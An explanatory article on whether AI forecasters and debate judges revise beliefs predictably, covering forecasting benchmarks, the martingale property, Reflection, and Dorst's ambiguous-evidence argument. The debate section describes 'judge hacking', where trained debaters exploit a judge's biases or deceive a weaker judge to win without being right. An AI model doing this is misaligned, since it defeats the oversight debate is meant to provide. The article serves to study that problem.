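# Testing whether AI forecasters and debate judges revise their beliefs in predictable directions

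## Language models as forecasters and as judges of debates

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can assign probabilities to statements. Researchers use these probabilities to forecast events, and they also have models judge which side of a debate is right. Researchers usually check a probability by waiting for the answer, but they can also track how it changes as the model reasons or receives evidence, which works even when nobody knows the answer.

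Suppose a model puts the chance of an interest-rate cut by June at 60%, reasons for a page without receiving any news, and then gives 75%. A single rise of that size is unremarkable, because the reasoning may have turned up something the first estimate missed. It is a problem, though, if the model does much the same whenever it starts above 50%. If it moves from 60% to 75% on a hundred questions, the final estimates were too high if 60 of the events happen, the first estimates were too low if 75 happen, and both were off if any other number happen. An observer can therefore tell before any outcome is known that at least one set of estimates is off, but not which. An observer who knew the model's habit could also have predicted the rise from the first estimate alone. A reasoner that can predict such a rise should already have made it. Probability theorists call this requirement the martingale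 property.

A model's *belief* is the probability it gives to a statement, and the term doesn't imply inner experience. The *prior* is the belief before some reasoning or a piece of evidence, and the *posterior* is the belief afterwards. The *update* is the posterior minus the prior, which is fifteen percentage points in the example.

### From a question to a probability

Forecasting platforms give every question a resolution rule that defines in advance what will count as a yes. Without such a rule, nobody could score the forecasts. Metaculus is a platform that runs tournaments for people and for bots built around language models. In early 2026, for example, it asked whether OpenAI would file its first registration statement for a stock-market listing before March 15.

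Metaculus gives all of its own bots the same prompt. For yes-or-no questions, the model is told that it is a professional forecaster at a job interview and is given the question, some background, the resolution rule with its fine print, the date and a long summary of recent news. It has to write down how much time remains, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes, and then end with a probability. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, so part of any lean toward the status quo in the final probability may come from the instructions.

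Other systems do their own research. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes a program that searches for evidence in up to ten steps. At each step it restates its probability, lists the main evidence on either side, notes open questions and chooses what to look up next. On one sample question, five separate runs all began at 50% but soon diverged because their searches turned up different evidence. Each run produces a sequence of priors and posteriors, which is the record needed to test updating. The design doesn't force this sequence to obey the laws of probability, since the language model generates each new number directly. Murphy also tried computing the updates explicitly from the model's estimates of how well each piece of evidence fitted a yes or a no, but those forecasts were less accurate.

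A forecaster can return to a question that stays open for weeks or months. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forecast the same question on several dates before it resolves. On each date, the model searches a news archive that stops at that date and reports a probability for every possible outcome. The cut-off matters because the experiment uses past events, and a later article could reveal the result.

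### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as its probabilities imply, so about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance come true. A calibrated forecaster isn't necessarily useful. If half of a hundred candidates will win their elections, a forecaster who gives each a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell the winners from the losers.

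The Brier score also rewards giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. If a model gives 75% to each of four events and three of them happen, the squared error is (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 for each of those three and 0.75² = 0.5625 for the fourth, so the score is (3 × 0.0625 + 0.5625) / 4 = 0.1875. The model would have scored 0.21 if it had given all four events 60%, and 0.2275 if it had given them 95%.

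A forecast of 75% does best there because it matches the event's true chance. If that chance is q, the expected score for reporting p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't control q(1 − q), and the squared term is zero only when p equals q. Statisticians call a scoring rule *strictly proper* when a forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting the honest probability. This property makes the Brier score useful for training as well as for grading, and Ye and colleagues based their model's reward on that score.

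A forecasting model may score poorly because it fails to find the relevant evidence or because it draws the wrong probability from the evidence it has. Examining how the model updates its forecasts can show that it handles evidence badly, but not that it missed a relevant article.

### Models against expert forecasters

By late 2026 the best AI forecasters were about level with expert humans on ordinary questions. The newest result comes from Metaculus's summer tournament, which Wilson (2026) reported on December 1, 2026, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot. A team of all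 274 bots lost by 12.08 points, so the parity holds only for the best systems.

The gap also closed on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

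Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the July comparison because the models keep improving while the human results date from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer. But the Forecasting Research Institute also concedes that its statistical link between 2024 and the present grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus result, because people and bots there forecast the same questions in the same season.

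Some of the AI systems' accuracy also comes from crowd forecasts. The three leading ForecastBench systems that Murphy examined in April 2026 all received the current crowd estimate in their prompt whenever a question came from a prediction market. A baseline with no language model, which used market prices where they existed and historical frequencies elsewhere, did nearly as well. On a scale where chance scores 50 and perfection 100, the baseline scored 69.9, the system from the company Cassi AI 70.8, and Murphy's own program 73.3.

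Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions but is weaker on conditional ones, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that top superforecasters probably still lead on conditional questions.

All of these results come from scoring forecasts after the outcome is known, which doesn't show how the model reached its probability. A model that starts too low and then always revises upward can score very well on its final probability, even though the direction of its updates is predictable.

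### Debate and consultancy

Some questions are never settled by an outcome, and the person asking cannot check the answer either. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way for people to supervise AI systems on such questions. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. Only one agent can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

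Large swings in the judge's belief are a normal part of a debate. In one example, two agents debate where a traveler should go on vacation. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge might favor Bali, then Alaska, then Bali again.

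The case for debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues use an analogy from complexity theory to show why a weak judge might then be enough. Suppose an agent states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number, which is more than the judge can count. The agent must also give the count for each half of the range, and if the total is false, at least one of those counts must be false too. The opponent points to a false one, the agent splits that half again, and so on until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

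They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. A simple classifier that saw only six pixels of an image identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When two agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal, it was right 88.9% of the time. Unlike these agents, which could not fake a pixel, agents debating in words can make a false argument sound good. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) left open whether the central claim holds outside easily checked facts, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

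In the original game, the agents chose their own answers and could agree. Experimenters now commonly assign them opposite answers, and the judge may be a weaker model instead of a person. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of judge and compared debate with *consultancy*. In consultancy, a single model argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge asks questions, but no opponent points out flaws in the argument. Consultancy stands in for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly.

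A judge's mistakes matter more when its verdicts are used to train the debaters. Training rewards a debater for each win, so it reinforces whatever persuaded the judge, whether that was a sound argument or a confident tone. If a judge reliably favors the last speaker, for instance, debaters can exploit that bias to win without being right, which researchers call *judge hacking*. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write their arguments at the same time because earlier work had found a bias toward whoever spoke second.

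### Testing a belief without the answer

Carro and colleagues could count right and wrong verdicts because they had written every debate question around a fact they already knew. Debate is meant for questions whose answers its users don't know, so they can't check its verdicts this way. Forecasting has a milder form of this problem, because the answers come later. A system can appear on ForecastBench's main table only after 50 days, Metaculus's tournament questions take up to a few months to resolve, and nobody can score a forecast about 2035 until then. To catch bad reasoning sooner, a developer needs a test that uses only the system's beliefs.

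Such a test needs a number for each belief, which researchers can get in four ways. They can ask the model to state a probability. They can compare the probabilities the model computes for "Yes" and "No" as the next *token* (a word or word fragment) it might write. They can give the model's text to a *belief reader*, a second model that assigns a number to the belief the text expresses. Or they can infer the belief from the model's actions, such as the odds at which it accepts a bet.

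The four numbers may differ, and even a stated number can need interpretation. The judges in the experiments by Carro and colleagues chose one of two statements and rated their confidence from 0 (not at all confident) to 100 (extremely confident). A judge who picks a statement with a confidence of 0 presumably gives it about a 50% chance, so a researcher has to choose how to convert confidence ratings into probabilities before computing any update. A belief reader can also introduce errors. If it assigns higher probabilities to firmer prose, it will record a rise whenever a model's reasoning ends firmly, even if the model would have stated the same number throughout.

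## Why a rational belief should not drift on average

Before a piece of evidence arrives, a reasoner can list the beliefs it might hold afterward and give each a probability. The average of these possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the reasoner's current belief, or prior. This theorem of probability theory is called *conservation of expected evidence*. Good beliefs obey it whatever the answer turns out to be, so a test based on it needs only the system's beliefs.

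### The theorem and its proof

Let H be a statement, such as "the central bank will cut interest rates by June," and let E be a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up, such as a weak jobs report. P(H) is the prior. P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is the posterior if the evidence turns up, and P(H | not E) is the posterior if it doesn't. The proof takes two lines:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

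P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The top line holds because when H is true, E is either true or false. The bottom line uses the definition of conditional probability, by which the chance that H and E are both true is the chance of E times the chance of H given E. The right-hand side is the weighted average of the two posteriors. If the evidence can take more than two forms, the sum has more terms but the proof is the same.

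Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a rate cut at 20% and the chance of a weak jobs report at 25%. A weak report would raise the forecast to 50%, and any other report would lower it to 10%. The average posterior is 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.20, the same as the prior. A forecaster might mistakenly raise the forecast after a weak report but leave it at 20% otherwise. The average posterior would then be 27.5%, so the forecaster would be expecting a 7.5-point rise from a report that hasn't come out yet.

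The result is much older than the name "conservation of expected evidence". LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reference page on a forum about rationality, also lists it as the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations. Economists call a set of possible posteriors *Bayes plausible* if it averages to the prior. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, also proves the converse, that if a set of posteriors averages to the prior, some kind of evidence would produce exactly those posteriors. In the example, that evidence would be a report that comes out weak 62.5% of the time when a cut is on the way and 15.6% of the time when it isn't. For a single update, the theory therefore fixes only the average of the possible posteriors, which can be close together or far apart, with one much more likely than the other.

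The proof assumes that a reasoner remembers what it knows and conditions on what it learns, so the proof may not apply to, for example, a reasoner that expects to forget something.

### The witch trials

The popular statement of the rule is *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who writes about rationality and AI. Its main example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and attacked the trials in a 1631 book. In those trials, a bad life proved an accused woman's guilt, but so did a good life, because witches were said to pretend to be virtuous. Both fear and calm in prison were treated as signs of guilt. Anyone following a single case heard only one half of each argument, so the reasoning was hard to fault.

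Suppose a court is 50% confident of guilt and would move to 70% whether it heard that the accused had led a good life or a bad one. The average posterior is 70% however common good lives are, so starting at 50% violates the theorem. If a good life counts toward guilt, a bad life has to count against it. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the claim that a lack of sabotage was evidence of a hidden Japanese-American "Fifth Column". Anyone who accepts that claim must also accept that an act of sabotage would have been evidence against one.

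It follows that nobody can design an investigation that they expect, on average, to raise their confidence in a theory. They can look for evidence that might raise it, but only by risking evidence that would lower it. If finding a piece of evidence would raise their confidence, not finding it must lower their confidence, though the change may be very slight. In the jobs example, the forecast falls by half when there is no weak report.

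### A likely direction with no average change

A reasoner can know which way its belief will probably move. The forecaster in the jobs example expects the forecast to fall three times in four. On a hundred such questions, the forecast falls by 10 points about 75 times and rises by 30 points about 25 times, for a total of about 750 points in each direction. A researcher who only counted falls and rises would wrongly conclude that the forecaster starts too high. A valid test has to average the signed sizes of the updates.

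Lopsided updates are normal for anyone who is already confident. If a person gives a theory 95%, a successful prediction can raise that by at most five points, but a failed one can lower it by far more. The rule also limits how often a belief can make a large jump. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, note that a rational reasoner at 5% can go to 100% at most 5% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a reasoner at 20% can reach 80% at most a quarter of the time.

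Questions with a deadline are the most common lopsided case in forecasting. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening on each day that it hasn't happened yet, and 30 days remain. The chance that it happens in time is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26.0%. After one day without the event, the chance is 25.3%. After two weeks it is 14.9%, and if the event still hasn't happened by the deadline, it is zero. About three times in four, the event doesn't happen in time and the forecast only moves down, in small steps.

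The rare jump offsets the small declines on quiet days. On the first day, the forecast has a 99% chance of falling by about 0.75 points and a 1% chance of rising by about 74, so the expected change is exactly zero. A forecaster who stays at 26% through every quiet day and moves only when the event happens looks steadier but fails the test, because they can only revise upward. On the first day, their average update is a rise of about 0.75 points.

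For the same reason, small samples can be misleading. If a researcher follows ten of these questions for one day, there is a 90% chance that all ten forecasts fall, even though every forecaster is updating correctly. Dropping the questions whose event has already happened is worse, because it removes every upward jump and leaves only the falls.

### From one update to a series

A *martingale* is a series of numbers in which the expected next number, given everything so far, equals the current one. Augenblick and Rabin write the property for beliefs as

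E[πₜ₊₁ | π₀, π₁, …, πₜ] = πₜ

where πₜ is the belief at time t, E means the expected value, and the bar means "given." Rational beliefs form a martingale because the theorem applies afresh at each step, with the latest posterior serving as the new prior.

The rule also holds over several updates. The chance that two tosses of a fair coin both come up heads is 25% at the start. After one toss it is either 50% or 0%, with equal probability, so the average is 25%. After both tosses it is 100% a quarter of the time and 0% otherwise, so the average is still 25%. A forecaster who expects to be at 40% on average a month from now should therefore be at 40% today, even if no news is due this week.

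The condition "given all that the reasoner knows now" makes the property much stricter than a zero average update over all questions. Suppose a model moves from 60% to 75% on half of its questions and from 40% to 25% on the other half. Its average update is zero, but anyone who sees the first forecast can predict the second. The property fails because the average update has to be zero among the questions that started at 60% and also among those that started at 40%. It also has to be zero after a recent rise, after a recent fall, and within any other group that the reasoner could have picked out in advance. Researchers use statistical tests to look for groups in which the average update isn't zero.

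A single series of beliefs is rarely enough to show whether a forecaster's beliefs drift on average. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will lose an election after any gaffe. An observer starts by giving the politician a 12.5% chance of winning, and each week that belief either doubles or drops to zero, with equal chances. If the politician wins, the observer's record reads 12.5%, 25%, 50%, 100%, which looks like strong drift even though each update was correct.

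### Accuracy and calibration are separate

Someone who answers 50% to every question passes the test, because a belief that never moves has an average update of zero. Someone who always answers 90% also passes, even if none of the events happen. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a person can also pass by updating perfectly on the wrong thing. If a forecaster is supposed to follow one football match but watches another, the forecasts will move just as they should for the match being watched, and the mistake can't be detected from the forecasts alone.

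When the outcome is known, a researcher can catch many of these cases by adding it to the end of the series as a final belief of 100% or 0%. The forecaster who always says 90% then makes a last update of −90 points on every event that does not happen.

A forecaster can also be calibrated and still revise beliefs in a predictable direction. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a person who forgets all earlier evidence and bases each forecast only on the latest signal. Suppose yes and no are equally likely at the start, and each signal is right 75% of the time. This person says 75% after a signal for yes and 25% after a signal for no. The forecasts are calibrated, since events given a 75% chance happen 75% of the time. But after one signal for yes, the chance that the next signal also points to yes is only 62.5%, so the next forecast will average 56.25%, a predictable fall of almost 19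 points.

The errors are easy to miss because they cancel when a calibration check pools all the later forecasts. Three-quarters of the events first forecast at 75% happen, so their later forecasts, which average 56.25%, are too low. The later forecasts for events first forecast at 25% are too high by the same amount. Grouping the later forecasts by the earlier forecast reveals the errors.

### Whose expectation

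The theorem concerns the reasoner's own probabilities. In the jobs example, the average works out to 20% because it is calculated using the forecaster's own estimate of a 25% chance of a weak report. A researcher studying many past forecasts instead observes how often weak reports actually occurred. The average update in those data should be zero only if the forecaster's probabilities are right on average. Augenblick and Rabin build this condition in by assuming that the starting belief matches the objective probability.

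Suppose the forecaster's prior is wrong. It starts at 20%, but rate cuts happen on 40% of such questions. It still updates correctly on each report, moving to 50% when the report is weak and to 10% when it isn't. Because cuts are more common than the forecaster thinks, weak reports are too, and they come out 34.4% of the time. The average posterior is then 23.75%, a predictable rise of almost four percentage points. Augenblick and Rabin describe this effect more generally. Someone who updates correctly from a wrong prior will drift, on average, toward the right one. The drift reveals an error in the prior, not in how the forecaster handles evidence.

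An observer who knows more than the reasoner can also expect a change that the reasoner cannot. Hart and Rinott (2022), in *Posterior Probabilities*, imagine that Alice doesn't know whether a statement is true and Carroll knows that it is. Alice expects no change in her belief on average, but Carroll expects it to rise because evidence tends to favor true statements. If Alice is the forecaster who gives a cut a 20% chance, and a cut is coming, the chance of a weak report is 62.5% and her average posterior is 35%. If no cut is coming, her average posterior is 16.25%. Alice gives these two cases chances of 20% and 80%, so the average she expects is still 20%.

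Researchers who select questions by outcome will see drift even in a perfect forecaster, because they are using information the forecaster didn't have. The forecaster's beliefs will drift upward on average across questions that resolved yes and downward across those that resolved no. A companion paper, also titled *Posterior Probabilities* (2022), shows that this continues through a series of observations. For someone who knows the truth, each new observation raises the expected value of the forecaster's belief in that truth. A fair test has to keep both kinds of question in their natural proportions or use questions that the researcher chose without looking at the outcomes.

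The effect can reverse when the observer knows still more. In another of Hart and Rinott's examples, there are three equally likely possibilities, and Alice wants to know whether the truth is one of the first two, so she starts at 66.7%. An observer who knows that it is one of those two expects her belief to rise to 68.5% on average. An observer who knows that it is the first expects a larger rise, to 71.3%. But an observer who knows that it is the second expects her belief to fall to 65.7%, even though the truth is one of the first two, because the second possibility tends to produce evidence that looks more like the third.

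### What belief data can refute

If observed drift can come from a wrong prior, it might also come from wrong expectations about the evidence. *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2021) examines when an analyst, even allowing for such expectations, can conclude that people are not following Bayes' rule, the formula that turns a prior into a posterior according to how well the evidence fits each possibility. Molavi makes the analyst's job as easy as possible by assuming that a large group of people share the same prior and turn signals into beliefs in the same way, and that the analyst sees all their beliefs without error. The only thing the analyst doesn't see is what signals the people expected.

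Even then, the analyst can conclude almost nothing. In Molavi's example, everyone starts at 50%. Later a quarter of the group is at 80% and the rest are certain that the statement is true. The average belief has gone from 50% to 95%, and nobody has moved down. Yet everyone may have followed Bayes' rule. Suppose each person had expected one of three signals:

| Signal | Chance each person gave it | Belief it leads to | How often it really occurs |
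|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 31.25% | 80% | 25% |
| Conclusive | 25% | 100% | 75% |
| Disproof | 43.75% | 0% | Never |

The expected posterior is 0.3125 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.4375 × 0 = 0.50, so these people expected no change on average. They were wrong only about the signals. The witch court could defend itself the same way by claiming that some third way of living would have cleared the accused, though no accused woman had ever lived that way.

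Molavi proves that the trick works in general. When a question has finitely many possible answers and the prior gives each of them some chance, every pattern of posteriors is consistent with Bayesian updating. Only a belief that rises from exactly zero would refute it, because no evidence can raise a Bayesian's probability from zero. For questions with infinitely many answers, the condition is slightly stronger. There must be a fixed number c such that the average posterior of every set of answers is at most c times its prior. In the example, c can be 1.9, because 95% is 1.9 times 50%.

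Molavi shows that the familiar rule returns if we assume the reasoners are right about how often each signal occurs. Their beliefs then fit Bayes' rule if and only if the average posterior equals the prior. In 2016, Shmaya and Yariv had proposed a weaker assumption, under which people may misjudge how likely each signal is but cannot expect signals that never occur. Under that assumption, if beliefs about a yes-or-no question move at all, some must end above the prior and some below it. The group in the example fails this test because everyone moved up, but a forecaster who moves up too often would pass as long as it sometimes moves down.

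*Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025) restates the result in a form that is easier to picture. The prior must contain a "grain" of the average posterior, which means it must be a mixture of that posterior and some other belief. The group's prior of 50% meets this condition because it is a mixture of 95% and 0% in proportions of about 53 to 47. The condition rules out essentially nothing for the yes-or-no questions that fill most forecasting tournaments. It is stricter for quantities with no upper limit, where it rules out posteriors that give extreme values much more weight than the prior did.

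Strictly speaking, then, a nonzero average update proves only that a forecaster either breaks Bayes' rule or is wrong about what evidence to expect. The difference matters to someone trying to fix the forecaster, but much less to someone relying on its forecasts. A model that keeps giving a 44% chance to a disproof that never comes is a bad forecaster even if it applies Bayes' rule correctly.

The ambiguity also depends on the analyst seeing only beliefs about the statement itself. If the people in Molavi's example had said in advance which signals they expected and how likely each was, the analyst could have confirmed that their probabilities were consistent with each other, and would then have seen that the disproof never arrived.

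## When a careful reasoner can expect its own belief to move

A reasoner with an accurate prior and correct expectations about the evidence can still predict which way its own belief will move. The proof that beliefs should not drift assumes that the reasoner meets four conditions. It updates by *conditioning*, so after learning E, its belief in H becomes its earlier P(H | E). It also forgets nothing, knows exactly what it has learned, and already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so thinking alone never changes them. People and language models violate all four conditions to some degree, and what we can infer from their drift depends on which violation caused it.

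### The reflection principle

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection:

P₀(H | P₁(H) = r) = r

Here P₀ is the reasoner's belief today and P₁ is its belief at some later time. If a forecaster learned today that they would give a rate cut 80% tomorrow, they should give it 80% now. Anyone who follows Reflection treats their later self as an expert, so their belief today equals the average of the beliefs they expect to hold later. Reflection therefore implies the martingale property. But it demands more than the theorem, which covers only beliefs reached by conditioning, because it requires the reasoner to trust its later beliefs however it reaches them.

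Van Fraassen defended the principle with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look fair to the person accepting them but together lose money whatever happens. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sets out the bets in general form. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance of giving the rate cut exactly 80% tomorrow, but thinks that even in that case the cut would have only a 60% chance. A bookmaker can then make three trades with the forecaster:

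- Today, the bookmaker pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the cut happens. The deal is off if the forecaster's belief tomorrow isn't 80%.
- Also today, the bookmaker bets 10 cents at even odds that the belief won't be 80%.
- Tomorrow, if the belief is 80%, the bookmaker sells the ticket back for 80 cents.

If the belief is 80%, the bookmaker makes 20 cents on the ticket and loses 10 on the side bet. If the belief isn't 80%, the bookmaker wins 10 cents on the side bet and the ticket deal is cancelled. The forecaster loses 10 cents either way.

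### Expecting to reason badly

The best-known counterexample to Reflection comes from David Christensen (1991). He imagines a drug called LSQ that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Under Reflection, someone who is certain that they will take LSQ tonight should already be 99% confident that they can fly. This is plainly wrong, because their current near-zero confidence is correct even though they know it will rise by almost 99 points.

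A bookmaker could profit here too, by paying the person almost nothing today for a ticket that wins if the person can fly, then selling it back for 99 cents tomorrow. Briggs argues that such bets expose *self-doubt*, which is a different problem from incoherence. The person's beliefs today are consistent with one another, but they include the belief that a later one will be unreasonable, and the bookmaker profits from that later error. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) challenges the betting argument more directly. If we don't assume that the reasoner is infallible, someone who updates by conditioning but violates Reflection faces no sure loss, while someone who updates in any other way still does. The bets therefore support conditioning better than they support Reflection.

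Van Fraassen (1995) likened the critics' examples to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens would disturb his judgment, and defended a more general version of the principle without relying on Dutch books. In *Reflection and conditionalization* (2023), he responded to Michael Rescorla's work on the subject.

The drug case is less of an obstacle to testing forecasters than it looks. An observer who saw a belief jump by 99 points and concluded that something was wrong would be correct, although the drift alone wouldn't show that the fault lies in the later belief. Drift is therefore still a sign of error when it happens because the reasoner broke the first condition by failing to update through conditioning.

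Briggs keeps a weaker principle, Qualified Reflection, which applies only to reasoners who know their own beliefs and are certain that they will condition on true evidence. It also assumes that they will receive exactly one of the possible bodies of evidence. Other reasoners should correct for the error they expect. If a later belief of r in H will overshoot what the evidence supports by D on average, today's belief in H, given that later belief, should be r − D.

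An example from Patrick Maher (1992) illustrates the correction. Persi, a magician, is about to report how a fair coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows, and you think he will guess if he doesn't, but he is so eloquent that you will believe him completely. If he reports heads, your belief in heads should be 95% but will be 100%, so D is five points. This error produces no drift, because Persi is equally likely to report tails and take your belief in heads to zero, which keeps your average later belief at 50%. Only a calibration check would catch the error, because you will be certain of every report and one in twenty will be false.

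Briggs defends Reflection in one of the cases that critics raised against it. A scientist at a small-town university seems to have strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but knows that most scientists in this position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, for good reasons. Luc Bovens (1995) proposed a version of this case as a counterexample, arguing that expecting contrary evidence is different from having it. Briggs replies that if the scientist expects to reason well from true evidence, the scientist should start doubting the hypothesis now. Most forecasters with predictable revisions are more like this scientist than the person taking the drug. They expect ordinary news and expect to handle it sensibly, so they have no reason to delay the revision.

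### Forgetting

William Talbott (1991) describes a person who is eating spaghetti for dinner and knows that they will later forget it. They will remember only that they have spaghetti at 10% of their dinners, so their confidence that they ate it that night will fall from about 100% to 10%. They can predict this drop, and each belief is reasonable given what they know at the time.

This matches the earlier example of a person who bases each forecast only on the latest signal. Over many dinners the person's updates average zero, but if an observer groups the dinners by the person's first belief, the average belief in each group moves back toward the long-run frequency. A language model is in the same position if it forecasts a question twice in separate conversations and the second conversation doesn't include what it found in the first. Its revisions may then be predictable because it has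 lost information, even if it reasoned well both times.

A reasoner can also expect its belief to change if it will later be unable to trust an accurate memory. In a case from Frank Arntzenius (2003), monks toss a coin to decide whether a traveler goes to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If the traveler goes by sea, the monks will replace the memories of the trip with memories of the mountains. A traveler on the mountain road is certain of the route but will be only 50% sure of it on arrival. The monks never alter this traveler's memory, but the traveler would remember the mountains either way, and so can no longer tell whether the memories are real.

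### Ambiguous evidence

Kevin Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, argues that drift can be rational whenever evidence is *ambiguous*, meaning that a person should be unsure how to respond to it. In *Rational Polarization* (Dorst, 2023), he asks why people can predict how their own political views will change. Dorst went to a liberal university in a city, while his friend Dan took a bartending job in a rural town. Neither had a strong opinion about whether guns increase safety, but both could have predicted which of them would come to believe that they do. Standard Bayesian models don't allow such a prediction if both friends are rational, even though they were going to receive very different evidence.

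Dorst's central example is a word puzzle. Someone tosses a fair coin and shows Haley a string of letters and blanks. If the coin landed heads, an English word fits the string, as "planet" fits P_A_ET. If it landed tails, no word fits, as with P_G_ER. Haley knows these rules and has seven seconds to look. The table compares how confident she should then be that the coin landed heads, according to the standard account and Dorst's.

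| What happens | Chance | Standard account | Dorst's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word fits and Haley finds it | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| A word fits but Haley misses it | 25% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| No word fits | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Average belief | | 50% | 58.3% |

On the standard account, Haley learns only whether she found a word. Dorst thinks she should also respond to whether the string looks like a word, even though she can't be certain whether it does. When she misses a word, the string's appearance should raise her belief slightly, but she can't be sure this response is right. Her belief rises a lot when she finds a word, because that is clear evidence, and falls only a little on average when she finds none, because that evidence is ambiguous. She can therefore predict that her belief will rise by an average of 8.3 points.

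This drift comes with better forecasts. Haley's expected Brier score falls from 0.25 before the search to 0.167 afterward on the standard account, and to 0.083 on Dorst's. Dorst proves that, among updates a reasoner can expect to be worth having, predictable polarization can be rational if and only if the evidence is ambiguous. A conference abstract, *Polarization is not (standard) Bayesian*, traces the disagreement with standard models to one assumption, that a reasoner always conditions on exactly one of a set of mutually exclusive bodies of evidence. This assumption formalizes the condition that the reasoner knows what it has learned.

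*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that the ambiguity disappears once someone specifies what Haley observes. She either notices that the string looks like a word or doesn't. She can have a prior for how often she would notice this when a word fits and when none does, and if she conditions on whether she noticed it, her belief won't drift. The reply accepts that real people can't keep consistent beliefs about every possible observation, so theirs may well drift, but it counts this as a shortcoming in their reasoning.

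A comment on the reply adds a betting argument, but it assumes the point in dispute, that Haley defers to her later belief. Suppose she expects her belief in heads to average 52% after the search. A bettor pays her 50 cents now for a ticket on heads, and 48 cents for the right to receive a ticket on tails after the search. Together the tickets cost 98 cents and are certain to pay a dollar. But Haley currently gives tails a 50% chance, so she has no reason to sell the second ticket for 48 cents unless she already defers to her later belief.

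The bettor does better to wait until after the search and then buy the ticket on tails at whatever price Haley thinks is fair. With the beliefs in the table, this strategy loses 16.7 cents whenever no word fits but earns 8.3 cents a round on average. As Dorst maintains, nobody can guarantee a win against Haley in a single round, but a bettor who plays many rounds should make money.

The same gap appears when Haley's beliefs are added together. Over a hundred puzzles, a word fits about 50 times, yet her beliefs sum to about 58. Dorst accepts this consequence and calls it a tragedy, because each step improves accuracy but the whole series leads somewhere the person would have rejected at the start. In the model, a belief of 66.7% occurs only when a word fits, and 33.3% only when none does. If Haley could see that her number was the rational one, she would know the answer, so the argument needs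 her to remain unsure whether it is. This is plausible for a person with a hunch, but it is a weaker defense for a forecasting model that writes its probabilities down. Ambiguity may explain why such a model drifts, but it is no reason to leave the drift in place, because a developer can compare thousands of the probabilities with the outcomes and correct the pattern.

### Learning by thinking

No real reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of pi. If that digit is a 7, this follows from the rules of arithmetic, so under the laws of probability an ideal reasoner must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A limited reasoner has to calculate the digit, and doing so can change its belief a great deal without any new evidence from outside. The theorem doesn't cover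 those changes. Much of what a language model does in its *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working toward an answer, is calculation of this kind.

Garrabrant and colleagues offer a substitute, built on an imaginary market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the reasoner's belief is the share's price. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no efficiently computable trading strategy can exploit for unlimited profit while risking a limited amount. They give an algorithm that meets this standard and prove that its beliefs have a property they call "no expected net update":

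Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)] → 0 as n grows

A program can quickly generate the list of statements φ₁, φ₂, and so on. Pₙ is the reasoner's belief on day n, Eₙ is what it expects on day n, and f(n) is some later day. As n grows, the gap between the reasoner's belief in φₙ on day n and the belief it expects to hold on day f(n) shrinks toward zero.

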